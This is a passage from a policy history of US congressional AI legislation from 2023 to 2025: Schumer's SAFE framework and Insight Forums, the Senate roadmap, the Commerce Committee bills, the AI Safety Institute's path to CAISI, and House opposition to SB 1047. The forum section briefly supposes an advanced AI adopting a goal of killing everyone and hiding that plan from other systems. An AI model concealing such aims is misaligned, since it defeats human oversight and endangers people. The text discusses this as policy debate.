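While Blumenthal and Hawley were working on their licensing framework, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was looking for a plan the whole chamber could accept. He based it on the argument that guardrails help innovation. He presented the plan in June 2023, held nine private meetings with experts that autumn, and published a "roadmap" with three other senators in May 2024. The roadmap set a target of $32 billion a year for AI research and related programmes but proposed no specific rule for frontier models.

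### The speech of 21 June 2023

Schumer spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The following is a rough summary of his argument, based on the prepared text that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*.

1. AI will change the world with or without Congress. It could help to fight disease and hunger, but it could also destroy jobs, spread misinformation, produce new weapons or become impossible to manage.
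2. Government has to step in, because companies may not adopt guardrails that their competitors can do without.
3. Innovation must be the "north star" of any policy.
4. If people think AI is unsafe, however, that will "stifle or even halt innovation altogether".
5. Congress should therefore aim for safe innovation.

The point about competitors is a strong argument for binding rules. A company that spends three months on testing may fall behind one that does not, so even a careful executive has reason to want a law that applies to everyone. The point about public trust is a prediction, and Schumer gave no example of a technology that had stalled for lack of rules. Near the end of the speech, he said he knew of no case in which humanity had reached new heights "only for us to turn back". If he was right, the public seems unlikely to turn back from AI either.

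SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security meant keeping AI from foreign adversaries and criminals, and protecting workers from losing their jobs to it. Under accountability, Schumer wanted to stop companies from exploiting children or people with addictions, prevent racial bias in hiring, and ensure that artists were credited and paid for their work. Foundations meant the foundations of democracy, especially elections. He feared that fabricated images of candidates could discredit elections as early as 2024.

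Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important of the four. Companies would have to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer and where it came from. They would not have to reveal their algorithms, which he said would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries. Here the two aims conflicted, and Schumer left experts and companies to find a fair solution. He admitted that even the experts did not always know why AI systems answered as they did, so his proposal would require something developers did not yet know how to do.

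Schumer's plan did not include a bill. He said that ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions for each senator, were too slow, and that AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted. He planned instead to bring the best experts together to do years of work in months, and then try to write comprehensive legislation. In the discussion afterwards, he declined to set a deadline but said the work would take months rather than years (CSIS, 2023). He also thought that no foreign law had yet captured the world's imagination and that other countries would follow a good American one.

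### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer hosted the meetings, which he called AI Insight Forums, with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 experts took part between 13 September and 6 December 2023, discussing subjects that included jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. The press and public could not attend, but many participants published written statements.

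The guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, along with union and civil rights leaders. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each participant had three minutes to speak before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. More than 60 senators came but could not ask questions. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent", according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

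Later forums had a better mix of guests but a much smaller audience. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. Privacy may have made the conversations franker, as the hosts intended, but it also forced outsiders to rely on the hosts and a few guests willing to talk to learn what the participants had agreed on.

The best-known agreement came at the first forum, when Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and everyone raised a hand. The question was too general to divide anybody or commit the executives to much, since a licensing agency, a modest disclosure rule and a federal law that displaced stricter state ones would all count as a role for government. Schumer conceded that no consensus had emerged on licensing or testing, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer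 says* (2023). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that some other companies favoured. Musk wanted a "referee" and compared AI rules to seat belts, which carmakers had resisted for years. Young thought that without rules the incentives favoured companies that released models quickly, but he had joined the effort partly to make sure that Congress did not overreach. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second forum, told Miller that the vote had at least moved the discussion on to what the rules should be.

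After the first forum, Schumer explained two new terms to reporters in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. "Transformational" innovation would maximise AI's benefits, such as helping to cure cancer, while "sustainable" innovation would minimise its harms and included guardrails. Defining guardrails as a kind of innovation made it awkward to oppose them in the name of innovation, but it also blurred the difference between regulating a company and giving it a research grant.

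At the same meeting, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, proposed spending $32 billion on transformational innovation, another participant, Rumman Chowdhury, told Roll Call. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that level of spending in 2021. The second forum, in October, was about innovation, and its 21 participants included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. According to the official summary by the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, all the participants agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026.

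### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Participants agreed much less at the eighth forum, on 6 December. Schumer asked all 17 of them to give, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end in disaster or turn out well. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had testified in July, told Miller that the people who answered zero for doom were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

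Two of the written statements show how far apart the participants were. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and so do not understand how they work. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He thought that building smarter-than-human AI without that understanding would lead to loss of control and most likely human extinction. He wanted a new federal office with the power to license frontier development. In the meantime, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. He also proposed a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition to keep anyone from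 building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, wanted to regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared a compute threshold to a horsepower limit on electric motors. A large motor can do more damage than a small one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate the devices and weapons. He thought licensing would help large companies shut out new competitors, especially open-source ones. The analogy is less convincing for weapons, because an AI model, unlike a motor, could explain how to make them. Ng accepted that a chatbot could offer suggestions to a would-be bioterrorist, but expected the laboratory work to remain very hard.

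He also estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity within 100 years. In his scenario, a leading system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1 percent chance), other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 percent), and the leading system gains the means to succeed (less than 1 percent).

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million

Ng presented this as an illustration of the method and called some of his assumptions debatable. The result is very sensitive to them, since making each step ten times more likely raises the total a thousandfold, to one in 10,000. The steps may also be linked, because a system capable of forming such a plan might also be good at hiding it. The calculation helps show where people disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement because nobody had data for any of the three numbers.

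Bourgon and Ng did agree that the government should spend more on studying AI's risks, including at NIST. Schumer went further in his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), where he listed the need for guardrails against long-term risks, and for someone to enforce them, among the points on which "we can all agree." The official summary, published five months later, reports that participants' level of concern "varied substantially" and that most of them supported more research and collaboration. It records no agreement like the one Schumer described. The hosts wanted consensus, but this group found it much easier to agree on research than on rules.

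### What the roadmap asked for

The four senators published their 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. They asked Congress to reach the commission's target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible", with emergency appropriations to fill the gap until then. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, gave the figure as a total for three years, but the roadmap's wording is "per year". Defence spending would be extra. The roadmap gave no figure for it, though Schumer said it would probably have to be as large, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024).

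The roadmap's passages on frontier models were much vaguer. It only encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not release any that "cannot meet industry standards". It recommended that committees consider a "risk regime" based on what a model can do, with proxy measures where tests were not good enough. They should also study the differences between open and closed models, and develop a framework for deciding when the law should require evaluation before release. Other frameworks would determine when to restrict exports of a powerful AI system, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. Finally, committees should define AGI better, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy.

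| | Spending on AI innovation | Rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At least $32 billion a year | A "resilient risk regime", not defined |
| Timing | As soon as possible | None given |
| Means | Emergency appropriations and several named bills | No named bill |
| Who would act | Named agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and NIST | Committees, which would first decide whether rules were needed |

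The spending list was detailed enough to include overdue repairs to NIST's buildings, although it did not divide the $32 billion among the programmes. The roadmap was less specific about rules. This was natural to some extent, because senators can borrow a budget figure from a commission more easily than they can write a workable rule. But the roadmap did not mention two existing frameworks it could have drawn on, one published by Blumenthal and Hawley eight months earlier and the other by Romney's group in April. It left open whether any test should be mandatory, who would run it, which models it would cover and what would happen to a model that failed. It proposed no regulator, and on liability it asked committees to consider whether new standards were needed.

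The roadmap was more specific about regulating familiar harms, however. In it, the senators supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and listed what it should address, and they told committees to develop legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Too little regulation, too much money

Technology companies welcomed the roadmap. Krishna, who had opposed licences at the first forum, said that IBM would "help bring this roadmap to life". Miller and Hendrix (2024) found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that most civil society groups were displeased. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union cited errors in software that screens tenants and job applicants, and complained that the roadmap only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about bias. People worried about more distant dangers also had grounds for complaint, because the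 roadmap did not mention extinction, as Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) noted, though its introduction refers once to "potential doomsday scenarios".

Many of the critics accepted Schumer's premise that safety helps innovation. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the choice between innovation and regulation false and asked whom the innovation was for. Five days after the roadmap came out, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report". According to Axios (2024), they argued that innovation would serve the public only if regulation and democratic accountability shaped it. This objection is fair on Schumer's own reasoning, because if innovation depends on guardrails, it makes little sense to fund it immediately and leave the guardrails for later.

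Several of the same critics also objected to the proposed $32 billion in spending. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned that it could subsidise the wealthiest companies. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, feared that it would strengthen the firms that supply AI infrastructure. Public researchers need chips and cloud computing, which only a few companies sell at scale. But part of the money would have gone to the government's own testing, including the AI Safety Institute, and the critics had no obvious reason to oppose that.

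Kak and West also called the forums a "stalling tactic". A year had passed without a bill on frontier models, but it is harder to show that the forums caused the delay. Committees remained free to act throughout, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework appeared in the same week as the first forum.

At least one outside expert, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, approved of basing biosecurity rules on a model's capabilities rather than on how much computing power went into it. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that the roadmap should also have asked Congress to clarify who is liable for models with certain biological capabilities, since uncertainty about liability might be holding back innovation.

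In his defence, Schumer said that committees write bills and that his group had meant to "supplement, not supplant" them. He had said in 2023 that committees must remain the key drivers of AI policy, but he had also promised to work for comprehensive legislation. A list of topics for committees to consider was a much smaller result. He also told the New York Times, as quoted by Fortune (2024), that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily, adding, "We didn't want to rush this," although a year earlier he had cited the speed of change as a reason to hurry.

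### What followed

Schumer hoped that committees would produce bipartisan bills that Congress could pass by the end of 2024. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three election bills. One would have banned deceptive AI content about federal candidates, another would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and the third would have created voluntary guidelines for election offices. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and had named the bills among its highest priorities, but none became law. Congress also did not pass the emergency appropriation. The Commerce Committee worked on its own bills, which relied mainly on standards and self-certification.

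One of the roadmap's smaller requests, that Congress consider legislation on intimate images shared without consent and other harmful deepfakes, may have contributed to a later law. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Congress had still not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models.

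## Standards and self-certification: the Senate Commerce bills of 2023 and 2024

Schumer's roadmap left the writing of bills to committees, and the Senate Commerce Committee already had two that took a lighter approach than licensing. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted companies that used AI for certain risky purposes to certify that their systems met federal standards. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, and Todd Young wanted to write the government's new AI Safety Institute into law and have it test models that developers submitted voluntarily. The committee approved both bills on 31 July 2024, but neither became law. The institute therefore had no statutory protection when the Trump administration changed its name and purpose in 2025.

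### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune, Klobuchar and six other senators introduced S. 3312 in November 2023. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) contains both their original text and the version the committee approved. The bill regulates AI according to how it is used, as IBM had recommended to the Judiciary subcommittee that May, and sorts the uses it covers into two categories.

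A high-impact system is one that a company deploys specifically to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or government services. A critical-impact system makes or helps to make decisions in criminal justice, in directly managing critical infrastructure such as power grids, or in collecting biometric data, such as face scans, without people's consent. In both categories, the system's use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate legal rights.

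Before releasing a high-impact system, and every year afterwards, a company would send the Commerce Department a transparency report on the system's expected costs and benefits and on how the company measures and manages the system's risks. The company could leave trade secrets out of the report. A bank that already managed its AI risks under its own regulator's rules would count as having complied.

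The committee's redrafting probably weakened this duty. The original applied to systems that posed a significant risk to people's rights, whereas the approved version applies to systems that violate them. A company would have to report only if it decided that its own system was dangerous or unlawful, and few companies would want to admit that in writing to a federal department.

Critical-impact systems would be subject to stricter requirements, including self-certification, in which a company itself attests that it meets a standard. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, would issue standards for testing these systems. An advisory committee of up to 15 people from industry, universities, unions and consumer groups would review the drafts.

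The wording closely follows the federal law on car safety, which also requires standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need official approval before selling a new model. A regulator buys some of the cars, tests them, and can order a recall. This works for cars because a test can show whether a brake stops the car within a set distance. Tests for AI were much less developed, as Amodei had warned, and the Secretary might have had to write objective standards before anyone knew how to measure what mattered.

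Sen. John Thune presented the bill as a limit on government as well as on companies. In *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), published by his office, he called for "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers, help entrepreneurs and "limit government intervention".

### One system's path through the rules

A software company might license a frontier model, train it further on data from power stations, and sell the result to electricity suppliers to decide which districts lose power when demand exceeds supply. This would be a critical-impact system because a mistake could cut off a hospital. Under the bill, the company would be the deployer because it retrained the model, and it would have most of the duties. The electricity suppliers would have none because they use the system as they bought it.

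1. The frontier developer gives the software company the information it needs to comply. This includes the types of data in the training set, the model's size and architecture, its foreseeable risks, and the uses that the developer permits or prohibits.
2. At least 30 days before release, the software company carries out a risk assessment, which describes how it tests the system and manages the dangers.
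3. The company sends the Commerce Department a report within 90 days of finishing the assessment. If it finished exactly 30 days before release, the report could arrive 60 days after the system went on sale. The department may ask for more information, but it may not block the release because of what it reads.
4. Once a relevant standard is in force, the company certifies that the system meets it. Nobody else has to check first, but the company may not certify if reasonable care would have shown the claim to be false.
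5. If the company finds that the system breaches a standard, it must tell the department, fix the fault, and report the details within ten days.
6. The company updates the assessment at least every two years for as long as the system is available.

If the company's repairs were inadequate, the department could fine it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater, though the bill includes no method for valuing a product. The department could ban a company from deploying a system only if the company had broken the law intentionally. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a breach of the certification rules. These penalties are mild compared with the prison terms and daily fines in Romney's bill.

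Certification would also have been slow to start. The department had a year to write a plan and could not issue any standard until it had submitted that plan to Congress. A standard would normally take effect six months to a year after the department issued it. If the plan took the whole year, no company would have to certify anything for at least 18 months, even if the department issued a standard immediately afterward. Once a standard covered a subject, companies would no longer have to answer the department's questions about it, so certification would partly replace disclosure.

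### Frontier models fall outside

The bill would almost certainly not have covered a frontier model released as a general chatbot, because it has no compute threshold and such a chatbot is not built specifically for decisions like who gets a mortgage. A model trained with 10^26 operations that could help someone design a pathogen would have needed neither a report nor a certificate, although a simple tenant-screening program might have needed a yearly report. In the hypothetical case above, the frontier developer's only duty is to inform its customer.

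The sponsors may have considered going further, since one line of the original bill refers to a "critical-impact foundation model", a term the bill never defines. The committee removed the term. It also narrowed the bill's one rule about generative AI. The original would have required most consumer websites and apps to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content, with an exception for small companies. The approved version applies only to platforms that mainly host users' posts, so it would cover a social network but probably not a chatbot's website.

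The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked Congress to close the gap by adding advanced general-purpose systems to the critical-impact category, letting the Secretary keep a system off the market if its risks were unacceptable, and raising the maximum fines in line with a company's revenue. Those changes would have turned a self-certification bill into something close to licensing, and Thune seems unlikely to have accepted them.

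### Putting the AI Safety Institute into law

The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST to study and test advanced models and write guidelines. Since no statute required the institute to exist, a new president could close it. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the executive order that led to its creation, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

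In April 2024, Cantwell, Young and several colleagues from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) to make the institute permanent. The institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, and it could use public information and whatever companies chose to share. Only the institute and the company could see information the company marked as confidential, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill gave the institute's director no new enforcement power.

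S. 4178 would also set up a separate seven-year programme in which developers could volunteer their foundation models for testing, with the national laboratories providing expertise and computers. The testers would give priority to security dangers, including models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Romney's bill covered nearly the same dangers, but under S. 4178 a developer could decline the test or release a model despite a bad result.

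Supporters described this as a policy for innovation. Young said that voluntary standards would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks", and Cantwell said the bill would support American competitiveness. There are practical reasons to think they were right. A start-up has no nuclear weapons laboratory, and much of the information it would need to test for nuclear risks is secret. Common tests would also help buyers compare products. The bill told officials to encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States, which would spare American companies from redesigning their products for other countries' rules. It also ordered a study of federal laws that hold back AI.

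OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill in the week of the markup, according to the newsletter Transformer. Some advocates of limited regulation also endorsed it, and the R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation* called it "a commendable step". These endorsements are good evidence that the bill would not have burdened companies much, but weak evidence about whether it would have made models safer. If Schumer was right about competitive pressure, voluntary testing will mostly attract the companies that least need it, because a developer that fears a bad result or a delay can decline to take part.

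### Cruz's case against voluntary standards

Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, saw the bill as the first step towards European-style regulation. In his statement at the markup, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products. He said their companies then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules, and applaud when the government creates a new bureaucracy. He called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture" and said the rules would protect large companies from competition and drive "real innovation across the Pacific to China".

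Cruz also said that the existential dangers were theoretical and that nobody had "actually seen such damage from AI". That was true, but it is a weak reason not to test for a catastrophe, because the proof would come too late to help.

Cruz's argument about capture is incomplete, because a start-up can ignore a voluntary standard and so cannot be kept out of the market by one. He also had to argue that voluntary standards would not stay voluntary. At the markup, he objected that Biden had told NIST to guide federal agencies and industry in "developing standards by which to regulate AI", and said S. 4178 would write that arrangement into law.

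S. 3312, the other bill on the same day's agenda, gave him some support. It told NIST to draw on its voluntary framework for managing AI risk when writing guidelines for federal agencies, including guidelines on how they might establish regulations. NIST's advice could therefore become binding even if NIST itself never gained any power. The clause in S. 4178 that denied the institute's director new enforcement powers would not have prevented this, because it did not apply to other agencies. But an agency would still need its own authority from Congress to regulate AI, and with that authority it could write rules without NIST, though they would probably be worse.

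Cruz was open to AI legislation but wanted it to be "incremental and targeted". His example was the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with Klobuchar and which the committee approved at the same meeting. He introduced his own broader bill, on regulatory sandboxes, in 2025.

### The markup of 31 July 2024

The committee took months to reach a vote. It pulled S. 4178 from a markup planned for May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire bill.

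Both bills passed the Senate Commerce Committee easily. *Executive Session* (2024) lists each as approved by voice vote, which leaves no record of how individual senators voted. The only AI bill listed with vote totals that day was the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7 and would have made a shared computing resource for researchers permanent.

MeriTalk reported that the committee rejected several amendments from Cruz that would have weakened Biden's executive order, but Transformer reported that several others passed. Some differences between the original and approved bills are large.

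| Bill | Subject | As introduced | As approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | "Significant risk" | Harm had to be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting, all at once | Any one of several conditions is enough, such as severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm |
| S. 3312 | Marks of trustworthy AI | Included "fair with harmful bias managed" | Replaced fairness with respect for constitutional rights and federal law |
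| S. 3312 | Investigations | No express power | The Secretary of Commerce may investigate possible violations |
| S. 4178 | Deadline for the institute | One year | 90 days |
| S. 4178 | The institute's functions | A long list, including research into model safety and tools for tracking harmful incidents | Seven functions, none of which mentions safety |
| S. 4178 | Equity in AI | Nothing | Agencies may not recommend designing AI to prevent unequal effects on protected groups |

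The last change, an amendment by Cruz, gave the White House seven days to forbid federal agencies to promote any of 13 ideas. Most had little to do with AI, such as the idea that one race or sex is superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The last four were aimed directly at AI policy. For example, a program for screening job applicants might reject women twice as often as equally qualified men, although nobody designed it to. Discrimination would still have been illegal, but no federal agency could have advised developers to check for such a pattern before release.

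The approved text of S. 4178 also addressed a complaint Cruz made in his speech. Outside fellows and contractors working for agencies under the act would have to certify that they would not perform functions reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would report each year on who was paying them.

The committee's changes brought S. 4178 closer to Cruz's position but did not win his support. They also made S. 3312 somewhat stricter, because far more systems would meet the new definition of significant risk.

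### The House version

The House Science Committee approved its own bill on the institute, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497), on 11 September 2024. Jay Obernolte had introduced it two days earlier with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the committee's two leaders, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Zoe Lofgren of California. The bill would establish a centre to study the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but it left out the Senate bill's testing programme, prize competitions and international work. A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans called it more "stripped down", according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*.

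Lucas, a Republican, used the innovation argument to support the bill. He said that it and the eight other bills approved that day "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements" and would keep American businesses at the cutting edge. He and Cruz agreed that burdensome rules were harmful but disagreed about whether a standards body would lead to them. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the organisations that endorsed the bill.

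Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had two complaints about the bill she was sponsoring. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which she thought would confuse people at home and abroad, since the institute's mission would not change. It also authorised only $10 million. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending much more, and offered an amendment to remove the figure so that Congress could provide more. Lucas called that "a blank check", and Stevens withdrew the amendment.

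Lucas defended the $10 million as twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work in fiscal year 2024. That is hard to reconcile with FedScoop's report that the institute received an initial $10 million and another $10 million that NIST obtained in July from a government technology fund. By that account, the bill would have authorised half of what the institute had just received.

### Why neither bill passed

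The two chambers' bills on the institute differed but were compatible, and Democratic staff on the House committee expected to settle the differences in negotiations. Finding time for a vote was harder. The Senate committee had acted just before the August recess in an election year, so supporters looked to the annual defence authorisation bill. This was sensible because, as Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened in that bill.

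Even after the election, hopes were high that some version would become law. Republicans were the most optimistic, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, and Obernolte said he was "very optimistic". But the final defence bill, which negotiators published on 7 December, did not include the institute. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) described the bill as the last expected vehicle for AI legislation in that Congress.

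Cruz was largely responsible for the bills' failure. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that he and a few other Republican senators had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, although the measures had broad bipartisan and industry support. Cruz considered them an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, had also been working on a larger AI package to attach to a must-pass bill, but that failed too, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

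The election probably strengthened Cruz's position. His party was about to take full control and he was about to chair the committee, so he had little reason to compromise in December. Cantwell reported both of her committee's bills to the full Senate on 18 December, four and a half months after the markup and 16 days before the Congress ended and the bills expired. AIP's tracking page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, lists no action on the House bill after the committee vote in September.

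S. 3312 was in a weaker position from the start. It would have imposed binding duties on private companies, unlike any of the nine bills that the House committee approved in September. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, but by then his party was turning from federal standards to blocking state AI laws.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute outlasted Biden's executive order. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never had the power to restrict anything. It wrote guidelines and tested models with their developers' consent, and CAISI kept doing both, with more emphasis on national security and on helping American companies. The R Street Institute nevertheless described the change as a move towards "promoting rather than restricting AI".

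Passing S. 4178 would have made the change harder, because only Congress could have amended the name and mission once they were in statute. It might not have changed the institute's work much. The Senate committee had already removed the word "safety" from the institute's functions, and the House bill, with two Democrats among its four original sponsors, had proposed removing it from the name nine months before Lutnick did.

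The R Street Institute thought the new name and focus might make it easier for Congress to establish CAISI in law, though Congress would still have to decide whether to give it any regulatory power. For now, CAISI depends on the administration's support, as AISI did. The effort to establish it in law has moved to a 2026 House bill, which ties that effort to the wider dispute over state AI laws.

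## House members in 2024: opposition to California's SB 1047 and the task force report

A week after Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI's existential dangers were theoretical, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar point about California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Lofgren represents San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, was also a Bay Area Democrat. She and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it in a separate statement. They argued that Congress should write any such rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and in December a bipartisan House task force advised Congress to regulate AI gradually and sector by sector.

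### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

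The duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered losses on that scale from a model that did, with little human oversight, what would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

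| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety |
| Before release | Test whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained |
| Within 30 days of release | Send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer |
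| Every year | Review the protocol, submit a new statement and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill was milder than a licensing requirement because no official had to approve a model, but stricter than the self-certification in the Thune–Klobuchar bill because outsiders would audit developers every year. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

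Wiener had weakened the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, since the final text still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation.

### The letters from Congress

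Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she wrote to Newsom with Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. An Assembly committee then amended the bill, and on 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that the bill had improved but that he should still not let it pass. They supported CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting, but objected to the duties at the centre of the bill.

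In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful". She offered few arguments of her own and mostly referred readers to Lofgren, the other House members and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would harm American innovation. Li also had a stake, as the founder of an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

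Politico suggested that Pelosi had a different motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". Wiener later ran for the seat, but Pelosi's view of the bill was common among Bay Area Democrats with no family interest in the seat, including Wiener's ally London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

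### An immature science

Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard tests that could show with confidence whether a system might cause a critical harm, so she thought it premature to base legal duties on such tests. She also believed the bill would make companies follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist.

She was wrong about the guidance, at least for the final version of the bill. Developers only had to "consider" it, and NIST had published a detailed draft in July. Wiener (2024) added in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the largest companies had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would do this kind of testing.

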